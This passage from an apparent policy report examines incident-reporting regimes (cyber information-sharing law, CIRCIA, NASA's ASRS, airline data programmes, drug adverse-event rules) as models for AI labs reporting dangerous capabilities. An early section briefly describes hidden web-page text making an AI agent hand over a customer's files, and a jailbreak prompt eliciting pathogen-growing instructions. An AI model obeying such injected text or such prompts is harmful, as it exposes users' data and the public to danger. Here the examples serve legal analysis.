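The Act appears to cover a report that an attacker logged in to a lab's network with an employee's stolen password and searched for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The attacker's internet address and search pattern are evidence of reconnaissance, and a description of any stolen files counts as information about the harm caused by an incident. A rule the lab wrote to detect similar logins is a defensive measure. The lab would normally have to remove the employee's name from the report.

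A method of defeating a model's safeguards is harder to classify. The Act covers ways to defeat a "security control", which it defines as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. If hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files, the method almost certainly qualifies. If a user finds a prompt that persuades a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, the safeguard was protecting the public, and the system may be unharmed. The lab could argue that the prompt damaged the system's integrity, but relying on that argument would be risky, because the user had permission to use the chatbot and the Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

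Daniel thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share. He would still like Congress to add new definitions, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

A test result showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon appears to fall outside the Act, because it describes neither an attack on a computer system nor a weakness in one. The Act allows the government to use indicators to respond to a specific threat from a weapon of mass destruction, but that provision doesn't make the test result an indicator. A lab that sent the result to CAISI would have none of the Act's protections. To keep the result from the public, the lab would have to rely on other law, such as the ordinary public-records exemption for confidential business information.

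Even for tests of hacking ability, the Act probably covers only some of the results. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the flaw is a security vulnerability and the lab can share it under the Act. The Act probably doesn't cover the broader finding that the model is good at discovering such flaws, though that finding may be the more important warning.

### Compulsory reports under CIRCIA

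Congress turned to compulsory reporting in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Covered companies must report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

CIRCIA protects these reports better than the 2015 Act protects indicators. A plaintiff can't use a report, or drafts and other documents the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence or obtain them through a court. Existing emails and computer logs remain available. Regulators may not base enforcement on information obtained solely from a report, unless they accept CIRCIA reports in place of the ones they require themselves. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it warns other companies.

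A company that stays silent can lose these advantages. CISA may ask the company for information and issue a subpoena if it doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours. The agency can then pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators. In terms of the decision rule, CIRCIA gives companies more to lose by staying silent and lowers p, the chance of a legal loss, for those that report on time.

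These reporting duties do not apply until a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organisations. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and set a new target of May 2026.

Under the proposal, a large AI lab would probably have to report the theft of its model weights if the lab counted as part of the information technology sector. A failed attempt to steal them would not qualify, because CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that threatened a system without compromising it. Companies may also report cyber incidents voluntarily, with the same protections, but this option does not cover a worrying result from a biological test, which is not a cyber incident.

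## NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. An air traffic controller had told the crew they were "cleared for the approach" when they were about 44 nautical miles from the airport. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. That altitude was safe only much closer to the airport, but the controller assumed the pilots would keep clear of high ground themselves.

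Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots reported it to an anonymous programme that United had recently set up, and United warned its other crews. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, regretted that the warning had not gone beyond the airline.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) draws the lesson from the crash that no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. However, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did receive notice of the United incident. The NTSB found that TWA and the US Air Force had also told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase, although FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no such problem.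 Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

### Why the FAA handed the reports to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), reporting an incident within five days protected everyone involved from disciplinary action, with exceptions such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. But the reports went to FAA headquarters, and the FAA promised to conceal names only on written request and as far as the law allowed. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months.

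Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting to the FAA. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that participants in an earlier FAA study of near collisions believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The main pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system would not work if the FAA received the reports, and proposed that NASA receive them instead.

NASA is a research agency and cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. It also wanted the reports for its own research into human error. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA provides the legal protection and most of the money, while NASA receives the reports and runs the system through a contractor. A committee that includes pilots' and controllers' representatives advises NASA. Patrick Miller wanted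 to copy this arrangement when he proposed moving the electricity industry's E-ISAC out of NERC.

### From report to alert

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, descends 1,000 feet too low, notices and climbs again. She reports what happened, online or on paper, and puts her name, address and telephone numbers on a part of the form called the identification strip.

Two analysts with aviation experience read the report, normally within about three days. They check first for crimes and accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and copies both to the FAA, all with the names still attached. The analysts also look for urgent hazards. If something is unclear, one of them may telephone the pilot. In the late 1970s, analysts tried to telephone the reporter for about 16 per cent of reports and reached roughly 70 per cent of those reporters.

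NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. She now has proof that she filed a report, and NASA can no longer identify or call her. A report to ASRS therefore starts confidential and becomes anonymous, whereas FS-ISAC's staff know which bank sent a warning.

Next, an analyst removes the names of people and companies, makes the date and time less precise, and may replace the airport with "ZZZ". The analyst must use judgement, because a detail that helps explain the hazard may also identify the crew. Analysts also combine reports from different people about the same event and label each record with the type of problem and its likely causes.

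If the wrong altitude was on the chart, other crews could make the same mistake, so NASA would send an alert to the chart's publisher and the FAA. NASA does not investigate the report first. Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts may not contact other people to confirm or refute a reporter's account. NASA also cannot require the recipient of an alert to act.

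Finally, the report may enter a public database, though AOPA says only about 7 per cent of reports appear online. Money is one constraint. Connell told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept setting records.

### The legal bargain

A pilot who reports to ASRS gets two separate protections. A regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, restricts how the FAA may use the report. The FAA also waives penalties under the terms currently set out in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), Advisory Circular 00-46F.

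| | Bar on enforcement use | Waiver of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement | The FAA may find a violation but imposes no fine or licence suspension |
| Legal status | Binding regulation | FAA policy, without the force of law |
| Who benefits | Anyone the report might incriminate | Only a person who filed a report |
| Time limit | None | Ten days from the violation, or from when the person knew or should have known of it |
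| Exclusions | Crimes and accidents | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, cases that reveal a lack of competence or qualification, and people with another violation in the previous five years |

Suppose a controller saw the pilot's descent on radar and told the FAA. The agency could investigate without the pilot's report and find that she had broken a rule. She would then show the stamped strip and keep her licence, but that finding would bar her from using the waiver for another violation in the next five years. If she had descended deliberately, the FAA could suspend her licence but still could not use her report as evidence.

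In the decision rule from the first section, the bar on enforcement use lowers p, the chance that reporting leads to a legal loss. The waiver gives the pilot a positive reason to report, because filing removes the risk, written as qF, that she will face a penalty if the FAA learns of her mistake from someone else.

### Volumes and results

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Pilots for airlines and air taxi companies sent 4,695 of these, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, and air traffic controllers 266.

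NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 246 reports. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, or one for every 11, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The rate may be lower now because many reports describe hazards NASA already knows about, but a staff with flat funding may also be missing some hazards.

One early case resembles the TWA crash. On a moonless night, a pilot approaching Las Vegas received clearance to descend to 3,500 feet, and a controller then gave him a heading. Worried about the mountains, he had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned it was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this kind. Eisenbraun recounts that NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas.

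*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the system's director at the time, describes a more recent case. An arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000, and a crew had to reprogram the aircraft's flight computer while descending towards an unfamiliar airport. After NASA's alert, the publisher admitted it had missed the figure in an earlier revision. It issued a correction notice and promised new charts within two weeks.

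Most alerts do not have such a clear result. NASA (2016) counted 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015 and received responses to 42 per cent of them. In NASA's (2013) breakdown of responses, 27 per cent described action taken because of the alert, and another 11 per cent described action that had begun before it arrived. These figures suggest that about one alert in nine prompted a change that was reported to NASA. The true share could be higher, since some recipients may have fixed a problem without replying.

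NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to broader changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that the system had saved lives, and cases such as Las Vegas make that seem likely, but he acknowledged that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen.

### What the database cannot show

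The database can't show how often a hazard occurs, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported. NASA's *ASRS* warns that the reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous, that traffic has grown, or that its pilots now report a larger share of events. Total reports fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic reduced the number of flights, so the drop doesn't show whether each flight became safer.

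The waiver probably distorts the sample too, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has an extra reason to file. Analysts do not verify reports, so even a detailed one can be wrong about what caused the incident.

The system is better at identifying possible hazards than at showing how common they are. After a pilot reported that his aircraft's wings had oscillated in light turbulence, NASA sent an alert to the FAA. The aircraft had been fitted with winglets, or upturned wing tips, after it left the factory. The alert led the FAA, which had more data, to search for similar events. It found about 40 and began a formal review of the risk.

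### Immunity or trust in NASA?

There seems to be no published survey of why reporters file. An official evaluation in 1979 covered whether ASRS had improved safety, but not reporters' motives. The aviation groups consulted identified significant benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. The best evidence on motives comes from three changes to the rules.

From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions. It withdrew reporters' immunity after about a year, the number of reports fell sharply, and the scheme closed. This suggests that immunity matters a great deal when reports go to the agency that enforces the rules.

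The change from the FAA to NASA in 1976 is more informative because the waiver stayed much the same, still protecting everyone involved in an incident and still setting a five-day deadline. But reports now went to NASA, and secrecy became automatic. AOPA's account implies a rise from no reports in six months to 1,464 in NASA's first quarter. Eisenbraun gives a tenfold increase, which implies that earlier programmes had received some reports. On either account, the waiver can't explain the increase. NASA's independence may not explain all of it either, because pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

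In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver but keep reporters' identities secret. He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

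The two sides compromised. From July 1979 the waiver protected only people who filed a report themselves, and it excluded those with an earlier violation. In return, the FAA wrote its promise not to use reports in enforcement into a regulation. Reporting did not collapse after the change. ASRS had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, and it averaged about 15,000 a year over its first 19 years. This doesn't prove that the waiver was unimportant, because a co-pilot could no longer rely on the captain's report for protection and so had a reason to file one too.

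Dan Namowitz, who wrote the AOPA article, calls it a myth that people file most reports for immunity, and notes that about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules. The other 58 per cent might, and AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a page of legal advice for pilots, says that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. Immunity is clearly one motive, but not the only one. Reynard thought a system might succeed without a waiver of penalties but not without the bar on using reports in enforcement. The history mostly supports him. Pilots seem to need a recipient they trust before they will report at all, and the waiver then brings in more reports, particularly from people who made the mistake themselves. The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

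### Individual pilots and companies

ASRS usually protects individual reporters. A pilot's main fear is losing her licence, and she can file a report without asking her airline. This matters because, as NASA points out, companies that run their own reporting schemes may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad.

At an AI company, managers and lawyers would normally decide whether to report a dangerous capability. They would worry about lawsuits and competitors, but the ASRS protections address neither, because they restrict only the FAA. Pilots seldom need protection from lawsuits, since most incidents harm nobody and so create no liability. Even airlines rely on separate programmes to protect them as companies.

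A waiver would also give a lab less reason to report than it gives a pilot who has broken a rule by descending too low and may have been seen. A worrying test result may break no rule, and no one outside the lab witnesses it, so the lab is unlikely to face a penalty that could be waived.

An engineer at the lab is closer to the pilot's position, and could in principle describe a near miss to an independent body without the company's approval. But the engineer would probably fear the employer most, and the waiver protects pilots only from the FAA. The engineer's protection would therefore depend mostly on secrecy, and with so few labs, removing the company's name might not hide much. ASRS is also not meant for exposing an employer. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) states that it is not a whistleblowing system, and its analysts delete the names of companies as well as people.

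## Airline reporting programmes and pooled flight data

ASRS protects individuals, but airlines hold much of the information that would reveal a hazard, in flight recorders, maintenance files and staff reports. Some of it is evidence that the airline broke a rule. Four US programmes encourage airlines to look for information about hazards and share part of it.

### From one steep descent to a shared database

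Suppose an airline crew descends too steeply towards a mountain airport and sets off a cockpit warning. The pilot can report this through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which airlines run for their employees. The airline's ASAP manager passes the report to a committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee accepts it only if it is detailed enough to evaluate, any violation was inadvertent and not grossly negligent, and nothing suggests crime, substance abuse or intentional falsification. The report should also be timely, though the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) lets the committee decide whether to accept late ones. Neither the airline nor the FAA may use an accepted report as the basis for disciplinary action.

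A pilot who reports through an airline programme gives up the secrecy of ASRS, because the regulator sits on the committee that reviews her report. But the committee can interview her, recommend a correction and make sure it happens.

Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely copies data from its aircraft's recorders and searches the data for unusual events, so it could detect the same descent even if the pilot didn't report it. A regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts.

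If an airline discovers that it never gave a crew training that FAA rules require, it can report the violation under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP), correct it and avoid a civil penalty. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) explains that the FAA wanted companies to disclose violations before its inspectors detected them. The airline must also propose a dated plan to stop the violation recurring, which the FAA's *AC 00-58C* calls a "comprehensive fix", and its FAA inspector must accept the plan.

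An airline can use Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), an FAA programme that pools data from the whole industry, to find out whether other airlines' crews have the same trouble as its own. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, removes identifying details from participants' data, combines the data and gives participants the results. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Only organisations that contribute may use the proprietary data, which leaves less room for free riding than ISACs' membership rules do.

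| | ASAP | FOQA | VDRP | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw data | The airline, and the union and FAA members of the committee | The airline | The airline and its FAA inspectors | MITRE |
| De-identification | Before other airlines see the data | Before other airlines see the data | None, since the FAA must know which airline to supervise | Participants see only combined data from other airlines |
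| What forfeits protection | Gross negligence, crime, substance abuse or intentional falsification | Criminal or deliberate acts | Disclosing after the FAA already knows, or not carrying out the fix | ASIAS offers no immunity of its own |

### What Part 193 keeps secret

A separate regulation, the FAA's *14 CFR Part 193*, keeps voluntary submissions from the public. The statute behind it, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, overrides the Freedom of Information Act and bars the FAA, and anyone it shares the information with, from disclosing it. The FAA must first designate the information as protected, and the eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* lists the findings this requires. These include that the information was provided voluntarily, that it relates to safety or security, and that disclosing it would discourage people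 from providing more. The FAA has designated ASAP and FOQA information, and added voluntary disclosures in 2006.

Part 193 still lets the FAA publish de-identified summaries to explain a change in its rules, and disclose protected information to correct a continuing hazard or support a criminal investigation. The regulation does not bind the airline, so after a crash, a victim's family can ask a court to make the airline hand over its own copy of a report. CIRCIA's protection for cyber incident reports is stronger on this point, because it keeps the reports themselves out of court.

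### Do airlines escape penalties?

Critics of voluntary disclosure argue that it lets a company break a rule, confess when discovery looks likely and pay nothing. The best-known example is Southwest Airlines, which told the FAA in March 2007 that 46 of its aircraft had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress a year later that an FAA supervisor had let the aircraft keep flying and had encouraged the airline to use the disclosure programme. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only after two of its own inspectors had complained outside the agency.

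A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA’s Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014), found that the FAA had become better at checking whether disclosures met the programme's requirements. But the agency often did not know the root causes of violations, partly because it did not require airlines to identify or document those causes. An airline could therefore correct one violation without fixing its cause and later disclose another.

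The FAA replies that forgoing penalties encourages companies to audit themselves and comply with its rules. The same audit accepted that voluntary disclosure gives the agency safety information it might not otherwise receive. This argument is good for violations that inspectors would be unlikely to find, because forgoing penalties in those cases sacrifices little deterrence. It is much weaker when an inspector is about to arrive. AIN's *FAA Outlines Limits of Voluntary Drug/Alcohol Disclosure* (2018) reports that, in its separate disclosure programme for drug and alcohol testing, the FAA refuses disclosures of violations that a company finds during an inspection or in anticipation of one.

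Like the ASRS waiver, such a programme would help an AI lab mainly where the lab might break an existing legal rule.

### Compulsory reporting in Europe

The European Union makes many of these reports compulsory. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff to report listed types of occurrence, such as near collisions, normally within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. People may report other safety concerns voluntarily.

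The regulation protects reporters through "just culture", the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but that gross negligence and wilful violations are not acceptable. This should protect a controller who misjudges the gap between two aircraft, but probably not one who ignores a collision alarm to finish a private phone call. The protection applies against employers as well as governments. Subject to criminal law, a member state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that it knows about only from a report.

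Accident investigators in the EU have easier access to safety data than those in the United States. EU authorities must send occurrence reports to a central repository within 30 days of receiving them, according to *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. Every aviation safety regulator and accident investigator in the EU has full online access to the repository. In the United States, a 2012 agreement allows the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to ask the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS board must approve each request and any publication of what the NTSB receives.

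If only one person knows about a mistake, the authorities depend on that person's honesty even when the law requires a report, so the EU combines its legal duty to report with protection from punishment.

### The collision near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33. Even at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

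The NTSB found that several organisations had been recording close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport for years.

| Source | Period | Close encounters | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
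| Pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | The public |
| Commands from airliners' collision-avoidance systems, recorded through FOQA | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Airlines and ASIAS |
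| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | The Army |

The number 85 appears twice by coincidence, and several sources may have recorded the same event. The largest figure, 15,214 encounters, equals 1.6 per cent of the airport's 944,179 commercial flights in that period, and in many of these encounters the pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight and been keeping clear of it, as the rules allowed. The 85 closest encounters, more than two a month, are harder to dismiss.

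Airliners carry a system that commands the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The rate of these commands is a common safety measure, but it missed the danger where Route 4 passed under the approach to Washington National, because the system gives no such commands to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. The airport looked fairly safe by this measure, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near bridges farther from the runway. To detect the risk closer in, they would have needed data on the system's milder warnings, which about half of the airliners using the airport did not save for FOQA.

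The FAA had better data but made little use of them. Its automated system ARIA searches radar data for risky encounters and sends them to staff for review. It flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the four months after the crash. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. In a statement to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) explains that the reviews were subjective and largely about whether anyone had broken the rules. The reviewers also did not normally look for voluntary reports. A second FAA radar system held similar information, but the agency used it mainly to study efficiency.

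Helicopter operators were largely unaware of the problem. A helicopter can set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system without having one itself, so its pilot may never learn of the encounter. The FAA had no established process for telling the operator. One operator that did find out changed its procedures. The Army had not joined ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, which it blamed on a lack of funding. Pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. PSA belonged to ASIAS, but its data took three to six months to appear there, and the airline could not see the FAA's radar analyses.

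After an airliner and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. A former safety specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility "look bad".

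More reports might have helped the Army, but the FAA already had enough information to act. Its air traffic branch was reviewing evidence about its own operations, and following the controllers' advice would have meant changing a route that helped it move traffic through crowded airspace. Confidentiality and immunity can encourage people to report a risk, but they don't make the recipient act on the report.

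The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review its data and act on earlier recommendations among the probable causes, and the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. In its final report, the NTSB made 50 non-binding recommendations. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify those involved. The database could rely on radar data, so it would not need to expose anyone who had reported in confidence. The NTSB also asked the Army to monitor helicopter flight data and find out why its pilots so rarely filed reports, and asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit data sharing at air traffic control facilities.

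The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, about six weeks after the crash. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the agency followed this with an interim rule in January 2026.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing knew things about its 737 MAX that the regulator did not. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

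*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Transportation Committee's investigation, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. The certification work assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result, although the FAA had authorised some of the employees who knew about it to act on its behalf.

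Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and some of the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know about the aircraft did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted. So even an attentive official would have had to work out the danger from separate documents.

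In 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when two sensors gave different readings, did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The company decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It told the FAA only after the first crash.

The airline programmes in this section were not designed to handle manufacturers' violations or defects. The FAA's *AC 00-68* (2016) gives manufacturers a separate route for disclosing violations voluntarily, and 14 CFR 21.3 requires them to report defects that they determine have caused, or could cause, certain dangerous events. The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement, and if it persuades itself that a fault is harmless, it may see nothing to report.

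An AI lab that tests its own model is more like Boeing than an airline, because it has a commercial reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably. A government body that sees only the lab's conclusion cannot check it, so a useful report of a dangerous capability would need to include the test conditions, the results and the assumptions behind the lab's judgement.

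## Drug safety reporting by manufacturers

Boeing kept quiet about a faulty cockpit alert because it had decided that the fault did not affect safety. Drug manufacturers have much less discretion over what to report. When a patient falls seriously ill after taking a company's drug, the company usually has to tell a regulator, even if it doubts that the drug was the cause.

This approach grew out of the thalidomide disaster. In the late 1950s doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide for morning sickness, and it caused serious defects in thousands of babies (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Why pharmacy students should know about the Yellow Card scheme*). Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, which let doctors report suspected drug reactions. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Digital evolution for ground-breaking Yellow Card Scheme* (2015) credits the scheme to Sir Derrick Dunlop,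 who chaired the Committee on Safety of Drugs. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, now runs it. Reporting remains voluntary for health professionals and patients, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, and the scheme operates alongside reports from drug companies.

The scheme was meant to give early warning, so it had to accept weak evidence. A doctor who sees one baby with a rare defect may reasonably put it down to chance. The pattern becomes visible only when someone collects many doctors' suspicions.

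### What manufacturers must report

In the United States, companies report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under 21 CFR 314.80, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. The rule covers any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related".

An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, a lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also count, such as a seizure that doctors treat without admitting the patient. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version.

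Suppose a pharmacist tells a company that a patient taking its new arthritis drug is in hospital with liver failure. The event is serious, and it counts as unexpected because the drug's label mentions only raised liver enzymes, a much milder sign of liver trouble. The patient also drinks heavily and takes two other medicines, and the company's doctors think the drug played no part. The company must still send the FDA an "alert report" within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must then investigate promptly, send any new information within 15 calendar days of receiving it, and keep its records for ten years.

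EU rules differ in the details.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reports due within 15 days | Events that are serious and unexpected | All serious suspected reactions, including those on the label |
| Other individual reports | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year | Non-serious suspected reactions within 90 days |
| Company's own analysis | Part of each quarterly or annual report | Periodic safety update reports |
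| Penalties | Withdrawal of the drug's approval, or prosecution | Fines from the European Commission for centrally approved drugs, and national penalties |

EU law uses the narrower term "adverse reaction", which implies at least a suspicion that the medicine was responsible. This makes little difference when a doctor or patient contacts the company unprompted. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2014), an older version of its guidance, treats every such report as a suspicion unless the reporter specifically rules out a link. The company cannot discard a report because it disagrees with the reporter's suspicion. A valid report needs only a reporter, a patient, a suspected medicine and a reaction.

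A duty to report only proven harm would defeat its purpose, because proof usually comes from combining many reports. It would also let the company, which has the most to lose, decide whether its drug caused harm. In return for the low threshold, the US regulation states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and that the company may deny that it is one. This should reassure a company's lawyers, but unlike CIRCIA, the clause does not stop a plaintiff from using the report in court.

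The company's judgement matters more when the event comes from a study conducted after the drug's approval. The company then has to send an alert report only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. Some filter makes sense, because a study may record every illness among thousands of participants, but this one gives the company discretion over some of the best evidence about its product.

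The duty also begins with something that has happened to a patient, as it does under the harm thresholds in some AI laws. The US definition of a life-threatening event excludes events that would have been fatal only if they had been more severe. The 2014 EU guidance does not require fast reports of medication errors and overdoses that cause no reaction, although companies may have to discuss them in periodic reports. Most near misses therefore do not have to be reported quickly. The US rules for experimental drugs offer a closer parallel to an AI lab's worrying test result. Under 21 CFR 312.32, the company running a clinical trial must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, again within 15 days. An equivalent rule for AI would require labs to report such a test result before anyone had been harmed.

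Companies mostly meet their deadlines. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives on-time rates of 96.9 and 80.4 per cent for the two types of report that companies send to the EU database. The rates for national regulators, which forward reports from doctors and patients, were 86.0 and 70.7 per cent. These rates cover only the reports that arrived, so reports that companies never sent do not lower them.

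### How regulators find a signal

A safety signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a reaction and that someone should investigate. The EU looks for signals in EudraVigilance, which held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing FAERS, its long-standing database for drugs, and six other systems with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System. The old systems together handled about 6 million reports a year. The new one publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the new system does not change what companies must report.

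Nobody can read millions of reports in search of a pattern, so analysts first look for combinations of drug and reaction that appear unusually often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a database holds 500 reports about the arthritis drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 50,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 200 do. Liver failure appears in 20/500 = 0.04 of the arthritis drug's reports and 200/50,000 = 0.004 of the others, so the PRR is 0.04/0.004 = 10. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 6.4 to 15.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this one result. However, an analyst who checks thousands of combinations of drugs and reactions will still find some high ratios by chance.

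The PRR is calculated from reports alone and does not account for how many people took the drug, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. If every case had reached the database, 20 cases would mean a risk of 1 in 500 if 10,000 people had taken the drug and 1 in 500,000 if 10 million had, but the PRR would be 10 in both cases.

The ratio can also rise or fall when the danger has not changed. If doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with damaged livers, the disease may explain the excess reports of liver failure. If a newspaper story prompts 20 more doctors to report old cases of liver failure, the drug's share becomes 40/520 and the PRR rises to about 19. A large number of reports about another product can hide a real problem, which analysts call masking. If the database receives 1,800 more reports of liver failure, all about an older drug known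 to damage the liver, the comparison share rises to 2,000/51,800, or about 0.039, and the arthritis drug's PRR falls to about 1. A working group of European regulators has examined whether COVID-19 reports caused masking.

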